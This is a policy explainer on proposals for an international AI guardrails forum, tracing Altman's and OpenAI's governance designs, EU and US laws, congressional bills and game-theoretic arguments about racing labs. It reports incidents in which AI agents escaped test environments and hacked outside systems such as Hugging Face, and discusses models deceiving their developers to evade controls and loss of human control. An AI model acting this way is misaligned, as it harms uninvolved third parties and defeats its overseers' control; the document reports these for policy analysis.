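# Proposals for an international forum on AI guardrails, and whether AI safety should be left to technology companies

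## What are AI guardrails, and who sets them today?

On 17 June 2026, during the G7 summit in Evian-les-Bains, France, the leaders of seven large democracies had a working lunch with more than a dozen heads of AI companies. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told them that countries need an international forum to draw up guardrails for AI, and that governments should not leave the task to technology companies, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026).

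A guardrail is any rule or technical limit meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow anthrax and a law that fines a company for hiding an accident. The argument at Evian was about guardrails for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Because one such model can write software, tutor a child and help a chemist, the rules mostly apply to the model and its maker, regardless of how the model is used.

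The most familiar of these harms is misuse, in which a person uses a model to break into a bank or make a weapon. Loss of human control is a different problem, in which a model does something its developers neither asked for nor allowed. This has already happened on a small scale. *Sam Altman says the world must accept AI's 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists unauthorised hacks by OpenAI's models against the Australian government and Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, as well as four incidents in which Anthropic's models got into outsiders' systems during security tests. The larger fear is that nobody will be able to regain control of such systems, perhaps because of recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work.

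The third worry is concentration of power, since whoever holds the best models decides who else may use them. The week before the Evian lunch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, citing a potential security issue, and the company took both models offline to comply. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told the Associated Press that countries cut off in this way "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position". So a guardrail against one harm can make another worse. Altman made a similar point in October when he said he would not give up the benefits of AI for a world with no hacks and no scams, because restricting access that much would deny people power over their own future. He drew the line at catastrophic risks, roughly where most of the laws described below draw it.

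### One test under four kinds of rule

A laboratory might test a new model by asking it the questions someone would need answered to make a dangerous pathogen, then scoring how much the answers would help an untrained person. The consequences of a bad score depend on the kind of rule the test is part of.

Under a company policy, the company decides which score is too high and how to respond, such as by adding filters, restricting access or delaying the release. It can also change that threshold later. Customers and journalists may complain, but they cannot hold the company to its original policy.

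A standard is a written, agreed way to test, measure or manage something. For the pathogen test, it would specify the questions, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the graders' qualifications, so that different companies' scores can be compared. A standard is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a sanction makes it binding.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is a relatively light law that lets companies set their own safety standards. It requires large AI companies to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the state attorney general enforces civil penalties against companies that don't comply (TechBriefly, *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53*, 2025).

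A stricter law could let the government block the model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a draft bill of this type, which Anthropic has shown to members of Congress and Politico obtained. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. A bad score on a set of questions would probably not be enough to block a model, because it is poor evidence that harm is imminent.

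A treaty would bind governments, leaving each to regulate its own companies. Each country would promise to make its developers run the test and to act on the result, and would need a domestic law to keep that promise. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already forbids states to develop or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectorate, so a country that suspects another of cheating has few ways to check.

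### Forums, standards bodies and regulators

The institutions that make these rules differ in what they can do when somebody breaks one. A forum is a standing body in which governments, and perhaps companies and experts, discuss and agree on rules. It may have no power to enforce them. A standards body, of which the International Organization for Standardization is the best-known example, writes the technical methods. A regulator is a public body with legal power to inspect, forbid and punish.

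At Evian, Altman asked for a forum that would also set standards for testing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has asked for a regulator. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it would be modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety in the United States, and could require tests and audits of AI models and block or reverse a release. The frontier companies are meanwhile planning their own standards body. This would be self-regulation, in which companies write and enforce the rules that apply to them.

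### The European Union

The European Commission comes closest to being a frontier AI regulator with its full powers already in force. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The leading developers are American, so the Commission's leverage over them comes from the size of the market they would lose.

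The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that it plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The case would depend partly on whether the Act covers models still being tested inside a company, a question its drafters may not have considered. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption includes such models, according to an October article in The Next Web. If they are right, the Commission has much less power over a model during internal testing, when these incidents took place, than it does once the model is on sale.

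### The United States: three states and an executive branch

American rules come from more sources and are less strict. Three states have enacted laws on frontier AI: California with SB 53, New York with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. All three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The report defends this light approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

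The laws are closely related. Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, writes in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that California built the disclosure rules, New York showed that a second state could adopt them, and Illinois added a requirement that someone independent verify the main disclosures. He wants other states to copy these elements until they amount to a national standard, and to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. This is a reasonable view of who has the expertise, and it is also what a company facing the prospect of fifty different laws would want.

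What the laws cover depends on how they define their terms. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that under the state laws a catastrophic risk has to involve deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident. A thousand small frauds by the same model would not count, however large the total. The states' definition of a critical safety incident includes a model using deception to get around its developer's controls. A federal draft that the Forum compared with the state laws left out this kind of deception.

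Congress had passed no AI law by early October, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, but the executive branch has acted without one. Its technical arm is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a stronger CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier safety. According to Lehane, the administration was still working out the standards, timelines and processes for testing how well models can hack in mid-July, although tests of new models had already begun. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) treats the administration's current approach as effectively a licensing system. The June order against Anthropic fits that description. The government can therefore issue a binding refusal to an American company even though no AI statute sets out the grounds in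 advance.

### The White House accord

Alongside these orders, President Donald Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House on 29 September 2026. Its promises had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence task force, or SI Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By the first deadline, 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

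By the end of January, the companies are also to write their internal control standards and set up independent committees to review whether they are keeping the accord, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面* (2026), which relays reporting by the American outlet Semafor. This order is odd, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before the standards that the auditor would check are due. The same account adds that the accord's "key areas", which the new controls are supposed to monitor, are still not fully defined, so an auditor who starts work on 1 January may first have to find out what to examine.

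Semafor called the accord nonbinding, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and Faisal notes that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. These descriptions probably understate the pressure on the six signatories, who all know that in June this administration forced one of them, Anthropic, to take a model offline. But such pressure depends on who is in office and their priorities at the time, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has given in to it.

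### Three bills before Congress

Several members of Congress want to replace this arrangement with a statute. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), her office's announcement of the SAFE AI Act. Her co-sponsor Don Beyer released the bill's draft text on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a day later. Targeted News Service carried both releases. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the July version of an older bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte's name is not on the new text.

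Hashim and colleagues write that all three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table is based on their comparison.

| Bill | Who tests | Who can block a release | Stage and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government evaluators who work inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026. Emergency halts almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
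| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent assessors | The federal government, through a licence that each advanced model needs before release | Announced 3 December 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent assessors | The federal government, but with no binding federal safety standards | First version introduced 23 July 2026; revised since |

An independent assessor is an outside organisation that tests a company's models or audits its safety practices. The main practical difference among the bills is whether they rely on these assessors or on government staff. Assessors can start sooner if they already exist, and using them means the government doesn't have to outbid AI companies for engineers. Anthropic's draft would let a company pay its own assessors as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but assessors could still favour the company in the hope of being hired again.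 Government staff don't depend on companies for repeat work, but they do answer to an administration.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". In the summer, by contrast, the sponsors of the first FRONTIER Act promised uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported.

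Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as happened to Hugging Face. It would also let CAISI limit how quickly a company's models become more capable and require a set level of human oversight of their development. In effect, CAISI could forbid fully automated AI research, which is how recursive self-improvement would happen. No other bill before Congress deals with this directly.

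It is the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party, though its only Republican supporter is Celeste Maloy of Utah. Hashim and colleagues see its timing as a bigger problem. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, which nobody expects, most of its requirements would not start until the summer of 2028.

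## What has Sam Altman proposed?

Altman has called for international rules on AI since 2023, but he has changed his mind several times about who should make them and how much power they should have over companies like OpenAI. He described one version, a forum, at Evian. OpenAI has published two more since, and neither specifies any power that an international body would have over a lab.

### An authority with inspectors, 2023

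On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence of any developer that broke its safety standards. He meant an American agency, but said the rules would have to become global to work. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, as a precedent.

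Six days later he set out the international half of the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written with Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. They wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The authority would cover any project above a set threshold for capability or for resources such as computing power. A limit on computing power is usually called a compute threshold, meaning an amount of computation used in training above which a model falls under a rule. The authority could inspect systems, order audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. They also suggested that the leading developers could agree, with the new organisation's backing, to limit how much capabilities grow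 each year.

This is still the strictest international design that Altman has signed, but it would have placed almost no burden on OpenAI in 2023. He and his colleagues exempted models below the threshold from licences and audits, and they judged that the systems then on sale posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies. They expected companies to adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily and individual countries to follow. Both have happened to some extent, as the company policies and state laws described above show, but nobody has built the authority.

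### A coalition of democracies, 2024 and 2025

In a July 2024 Washington Post op-ed, *Who will control the future of AI?*, Altman argued that the United States should lead a coalition of like-minded countries so that democracies would shape the technology before authoritarian governments could. He now presented an IAEA for AI as just one possible model, alongside ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses. Most of the op-ed dealt with security, data centres and trade.

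OpenAI later built a business programme, OpenAI for Countries, around the same idea. The programme began in 2025, and its security document lists a "broad international coalition to promote U.S.-built democratic AI" among OpenAI's aims. Members of such a coalition are customers at least as much as rule-makers. Members of the 2026 forum would also be customers to some extent, since it would reward countries with access to technology that American companies sell.

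OpenAI returned to shared safety rules in November 2025, when its *AI progress and recommendations* urged frontier labs to agree on safety principles and share their research. It also suggested that studying the risks could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it neared recursive self-improvement. *Our principles*, published in 2026, says OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and rival developers to solve a serious problem before going further.

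### May and June 2026: China, then the G7

In mid-May 2026 OpenAI supported a global body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. Altman still wanted the United States to lead, but including China was a large change from two years earlier, when he had wanted a coalition to keep democracies ahead of China.

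In its blueprint for US federal rules, published at the start of June, OpenAI asked for less than Altman had asked of the Senate. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the evaluator in this plan cannot block a deployment. The agency Altman described in 2023 could have withdrawn the developer's licence.

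Two weeks after the blueprint, Altman asked G7 leaders in Evian for an international forum and common testing standards. He explained the details in a Financial Times op-ed on 1 July.

### The forum in the Financial Times

According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), Altman proposed a "US-led international forum" that would establish accepted standards, provide impartial expert analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are, and give access to the technology to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Its members would include government representatives, independent technical experts and unspecified others. Altman added that it could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs". He cited aviation safety rules, international financial standards and, again, the IAEA as precedents.

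The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan published the op-ed in Arabic as *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع* ("How we can make AI safe for everyone"). Altman (2026) imagines that countries would earn membership by following the forum's rules. Companies in those countries would undergo regular audits and certification, and in return would get dependable access to advanced systems. He thinks the countries at the G7 summit might be ideal to start with. He does not mention China, but he notes that the IAEA was founded early in the Cold War, so he had probably not given up on including a rival.

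It is easier to see what this would involve with an example. Suppose that Velland is a country of eight million people with no frontier lab of its own. Its largest drug company, Tessel, wants to use the newest American model to design vaccines. (The conditions for membership and access here are Altman's, and the details are invented.)

The forum's experts study the model and report that it is excellent at designing vaccines and, with its filters off, nearly as good at designing viruses. The forum then adopts a standard requiring any company that wants the unfiltered version to vet its staff, secure its computers and log every request. Velland's government accepts the forum's rules and becomes a member, which presumably means passing a law so that it can hold its own companies to them. An auditor visits Tessel, checks the staff records and the logs, and certifies the company. Tessel then gets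 the model, and the auditor returns the following year.

If Tessel has stopped keeping its logs by then, it would presumably lose its certificate and its access to the model. If Velland's government stops enforcing the rules altogether, every company in the country might lose access, including those that follow the rules. Altman does not spell out either penalty, but both follow from making access conditional on following the rules.

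Altman's design is least developed on the labs themselves. He explains how a customer like Tessel would qualify to use a frontier model, but not how the lab that built the model would qualify to build it. The threat of losing access would not work on a lab, which already has its own model. The forum would also depend on either the labs or the US government to carry out that threat by refusing sales to countries outside the forum.

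### Altman's reasons

Altman first argues that the forum could "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". If one lab spends an extra month testing a model and its rival doesn't, the careful lab may lose customers, so both have a reason to test less than they would like. A rule that applies to both would remove this disadvantage. OpenAI has since offered its own experience as evidence. It says it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a while in September, "at a real competitive cost", when an agent got out of an isolated test environment. A lab can evidently stop without a treaty, but if each pause sets it back against competitors, it will probably pause less often than it should.

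The democratic argument is that citizens and their elected representatives should make the rules for the technology that labs build. Altman wrote that a handful of companies in San Francisco should not make the most consequential decisions about how people use AI. This is a good argument for almost any kind of legislation, but a weaker one for this forum, because Velland's voters would elect a government that then signed up to rules written elsewhere, under American leadership. Whether that is much more democratic than a decision in San Francisco depends on how much say Velland has in those rules.

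Altman also wants the benefits to reach everyone, and wrote that people should "determine for themselves how best to use it". A small country that can be cut off from the best models has little control over its own use of them, so a dependable right of access would be worth a lot to Velland. It would also benefit OpenAI, which sells access and would gain a larger market of certified customers. That interest may help explain why the forum would offer members access to existing models rather than money or computing power to build their own, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

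Altman's last reason was a warning that without global safety standards, severe restrictions would be the only option left, perhaps imposed by each country on its own. Recent events supported this warning. Washington had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and, according to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to a group of government-approved partners. But "the only option" is too strong, since the EU and three American states have separately regulated frontier AI without such severe restrictions. Still, governments that have agreed on nothing in advance seem likely to respond to a frightening accident with a ban.

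### What the op-ed leaves open

Altman left out most of the details needed to draft the forum's charter, including its voting rules. "US-led" could mean that the United States hosts the forum, chairs it or can veto its decisions. With a veto, the United States could block a decision against an American lab even if every other member supported it. Because the leading developers are American, the voting rules might determine whether the forum can act as a check on them at all.

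Altman did not say who would pay for the forum either. If the labs did, the forum would have a conflict of interest, like an auditor paid by the company it audits. If governments did, they would have to offer salaries high enough to attract people who understand frontier models, most of whom have much better offers elsewhere.

Altman also did not say who would judge the labs, or whether the labs would get a seat or a vote on the forum. The independent experts are the obvious candidates for judges, but the "others" on the forum might include the labs themselves.

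If a lab refused an audit, the forum could tell its members to stop buying from that lab. This would hurt a company with many foreign customers much more than one that mainly used its best model internally to speed up its own research. To do more than that, the forum would need a government with legal power over the lab, which in most cases would be the American one. It would also have to know that something was wrong. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question, because outsiders can barely see into the data centres where labs train models. It also reports that analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, advised the G7 to accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

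Access also loses value as a reward as the alternatives improve. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) expects models from around the world, including open ones that anyone can download, to keep getting closer to today's frontier. If Velland can download nearly as good a model, it has less reason to accept the audits.

### September 2026: standards without a forum

Lehane published that essay on 9 September, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. He asked for "compatible" international approaches to measuring capabilities, managing risk and preserving human control, but did not mention a forum. He also raised the question of when and how development should slow down or stop, which Altman had left out of the op-ed.

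Lehane wanted Congress to pass mandatory rules, and argued that the United States needed credible standards at home if it was going to lead abroad. In the meantime, he said, the labs should start on voluntary standards, with or without government support, to complement legislation. He conceded that frontier labs today "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks. The binding rules in his plan are domestic and would apply only to the handful of well-resourced frontier labs.

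On 21 September, OpenAI expanded on the international part in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The proposal would build on the AI safety institutes of ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore and the UK. Standards would be set through CAISI, the American testing office, and national industry bodies, according to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026). China is not on the list, although American and Chinese officials had discussed that same weekend how to notify each other of serious AI incidents, according to *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026).

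The standards would cover recursive self-improvement. One set would be for measuring how much of an AI company's research is already done without people. Another would specify which automated research processes should trigger an immediate human review. A third would give every country the same severity levels for incidents. An OpenAI official told Curi that the incident standards should cover events in tests before a model's release as well as those in the real world. That would include the Hugging Face break-in, which happened at a stage the EU's AI Act may not cover.

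OpenAI said the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to write them into its own law. Constantin lists the proposal's precedents as aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their national authority. The list does not include the IAEA, which has inspectors. The table compares these standards with the two earlier designs.

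| | Authority, May 2023 | Forum, July 2026 | Standards, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any project above a threshold | Member countries, their companies and, in some unstated way, the labs | Frontier developers in countries that adopt the standards |
| Checks | Inspections, audits and tests | Regular audits of companies | Common measurements and incident reports |
| Power over a release | Could restrict deployment | None stated | None |
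| Reason to comply | The authority's own powers | Access to the technology | National law, where a government passes one |

OpenAI still wanted the United States to lead. The company warned that the country would otherwise watch "a fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system" take hold around it, according to a Reuters story quoted in The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts to* (2026). Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026) described the plan as a coalition, the word Altman used in 2024.

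One clear advantage of the weaker design is that a government can take part without giving anything up. It may also be the most that the United States would accept. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead, but President Trump said that the country "rejects" global governance, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), so he objected in principle to anything resembling the 2023 authority.

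Altman took the proposal to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He named loss of human control and concentration of power as the two main dangers. He wanted common standards for testing, risk assessment and human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify each other's compliance. He also wanted rapid incident reports and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. He repeated the democratic argument from July almost unchanged, saying that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

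Altman went further than OpenAI's written proposal by saying that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. This is close to what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Altman's version would apply before training, much earlier than most tests. He also told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Nobody can reduce the risk from a new frontier model to exactly zero, so if he meant this literally, no lab could train one. He presumably meant that the case has to be very strong. A standard would need to settle how strong it must be and who would have to be convinced.

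### November 2026: a ceiling on superintelligence

OpenAI next worked on pacing, its term for keeping safety research ahead of capabilities. In the autumn, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* said that pacing would combine collective action among the labs with government measures to change incentives, help with monitoring and encourage international collaboration. OpenAI promised concrete proposals soon.

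On 30 November Altman and Brockman published an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each threshold, a lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

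This revives part of the 2023 plan. Altman and Brockman wrote then about capping how fast capabilities grow each year, and they now want to cap the level of capability. A new international organisation was to back the 2023 cap, but the new essay primarily addresses other companies: "This is a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make."

The labs need a common measure to tell when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which Altman and Brockman call their "closest approximation of model IQ". The model reads a passage piece by piece and assigns a probability to every possible next piece at each point. If the pieces that actually come next get a probability of one in eight on average (the geometric mean), the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower scores.

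Perplexity has some appeal as a yardstick because it can keep falling after a model gets full marks on an exam, when the exam can no longer measure progress. But the score depends on the text, so a shared limit would need a shared text that every lab kept out of its training data. OpenAI's published scores, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), measure how well its models predict the company's own code, which its rivals can't see. Further training and better tools can also make a model much more useful, or more dangerous, without improving its perplexity. And it is hard to see how the score would measure capability "relative to people", because Buck Shlegeris and colleagues showed in 2022 that even small language models predict the next word better than humans do.

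In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian researcher on online learning, called the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems a little harsh, since a limit that moves only when a lab has proved something is still a limit, but somebody other than the lab has to examine the proof. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. They do write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but until some public body has that job, each lab would decide for itself.

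## Why might companies be the wrong ones to set AI safety rules alone?

In the United States, letting the labs decide is now close to official policy. President Trump called the White House accord of 29 September "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed the accord too, but told reporters it was only "a start". He, Altman, Bill Gates, Nick Clegg and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio all say that companies should not write the rules alone. Some of their reasons, if they are right, support stronger conclusions than Altman would like.

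### Competition punishes caution

Altman argued in July that a forum could protect labs from commercial pressure to race. In September he told Fortune that the industry could not let "egos or incentives for profit" get in the way of safety (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Amodei also warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

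We can make the argument exact with a small game between two labs, A and B. Each lab chooses to be either careful, testing a model fully before building on it, or fast. The payoffs are invented and represent everything a lab cares about, including money, reputation and not causing a disaster. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
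| **A is fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 for being careful and 5 for being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 for being careful and 1 for being fast. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both go fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to be careful doesn't help, because each lab would gain by breaking the promise.

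A rule can change the result if the penalty for breaking it is large enough and likely enough. Let p be the chance that somebody detects a fast lab and F the penalty, in the same units as the payoffs, so that the average penalty for going fast is pF. Against a careful rival, going fast now brings 5 − pF, which is worse than the 3 from being careful only if pF is greater than 2. Against a fast rival, it brings 1 − pF, which is worse than 0 if pF is greater than 1. Being careful is therefore better in both cases only if pF is greater than 2. This means the penalty has to exceed 4 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 20, or four times the payoff for winning the race, if they catch one in ten.

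Under a weak rule, where the expected penalty pF is between 1 and 2, a lab still gains by racing against a careful rival but no longer gains by racing against a fast one. The stable outcomes then have one fast lab and one careful lab, and the careful lab gets nothing. The White House accord is weaker still because, as Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, it gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing sanctions. Without sanctions, F is zero, so pF is zero however good the auditors are.

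### When trust would be enough

If the payoff for going fast against a careful rival is 2 instead of 5, perhaps because customers avoid a lab that cuts corners, A prefers to be careful when B is careful, by 3 to 2. When B goes fast, A still prefers to go fast, by 1 to 0. This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes, one where both labs are careful and one where both go fast.

A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will be careful with probability q, then care is worth 3q to A on average, and speed is worth 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q, so care is better whenever q is above one half. Each lab will therefore choose care without the threat of a penalty if it has enough reason to believe the other will too. A forum with no powers of enforcement could supply that reason by comparing test results or letting each lab's engineers see how the others run their checks.

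Companies might need a government's help even to coordinate with each other on safety, because rivals who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" for this reason.

The right kind of forum depends on whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or only need to coordinate. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma and governments set up a voluntary forum, every lab will sign the principles and keep racing. Treating labs that only need to coordinate as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma would probably do less harm, but governments could spend years negotiating inspections and fines when sharing information would have been enough.

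Amodei's "race to the top" is in effect a claim that companies gain less from speed than they seem to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is the best reply to the racing argument, because it relies on the market to reward caution. But the evidence is an anecdote from Anthropic's chief executive that reflects well on his own company. Amodei also concedes that the effect is stronger when the careful company is in the lead, which gives a careful company a reason to move fast enough to stay there.

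Bengio, who spoke just before Altman at the UN Security Council on 23 September, said that the race "is not a law of nature" and that the labs could choose to slow down. But he added that "we shouldn't count on it", according to *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. The two-lab game is consistent with both points, because each lab can choose to be careful, but in the first version neither does.

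The labs' statements are poor evidence of which game they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab wants its rival to slow down, so it has good reason to praise restraint. Altman's remarks to OpenAI's staff in September are consistent with either game. He said the company might coordinate a pause with other labs but that it was unclear whether they would all agree, according to a Bloomberg report that Oreskovic relays.

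Actions that put a lab at a disadvantage are better evidence, though the evidence so far is hard to interpret. OpenAI said in August that it had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). If its rivals kept training, the pause fits neither game, because a lab that is careful alone gets nothing in both. In that case, either the pause set OpenAI back little, or labs fear accidents more than these payoffs allow. ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models within days of their calls to pace the frontier. But companies prepare releases long in advance, and Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting technical progress.

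The strongest evidence for whether labs face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game would be how one lab acts once it knows a rival has slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma it would keep going, and in an assurance game it would slow down too. Collecting that evidence would require someone with access to both labs.

The labs' requests also suggest that they think they are in something closer to the first game. OpenAI wants mandatory federal rules, and Amodei argued in June that the government should have "the power to block or deter deployment" of models with unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. A lab that thought trust was enough would have little use for penalties.

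Real labs also face this choice more than once. If they can see each other's choices, and each would respond to a rival's first fast move by going fast forever, they can all stay careful even under the original payoffs, provided each values the next round at least half as much as the current one. Recursive self-improvement could undermine this, because a lab that expected one decisive lead would not care much about the next round.

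### People who never chose the product bear the harm

The payoffs in both games count only the labs' own gains and losses, so even two careful labs might take more risk than the rest of the world would accept. Economists call a loss that falls on outsiders an externality. Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test, and neither did the US Commerce Department or the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose websites OpenAI's agents also accessed this year, as Görgen notes.

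Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, sees bad actors with AI tools as the more present danger and called it "completely irresponsible" for AI to have no safeguards, according to Chen (2026), in *Bill Gates says it's 'completely irresponsible' for AI to not have safeguards*. If somebody uses an AI model to hack a hospital, the patients may never have used one. Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026) reported that Gates wants safeguards that go beyond self-regulation, including a law from Congress. He repeated the appeal on 4 December, when he also told Axios that the country must prepare for Depression-scale job losses, according to Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*.

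If courts make companies pay for the damage they do, companies will take ordinary accidents into account without any safety rules. But they won't fully account for the largest ones, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $50 billion. A company worth $1.4 trillion, roughly the valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September, can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is $14 billion. It would gain from going ahead for a profit of $20 billion, even though the expected harm to the world is $50 billion. Bengio's answer is to require liability insurance along with licences. An insurer would at least want to inspect a lab before covering it, though no insurer could pay for a catastrophe of this size either.

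A better reply is that delay also harms people who have no say in it. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. Nobody can sue over a medicine that arrived too late, so the harm from too much caution is an externality as well. This is a good reason to weigh the harms of delay against the harms of haste, but a company that profits from speed is not an obvious choice to do that.

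### Nobody elected the labs

Altman's main argument is about democracy. He told the Security Council, according to Stanciuc, that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. Bengio said more simply that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all."

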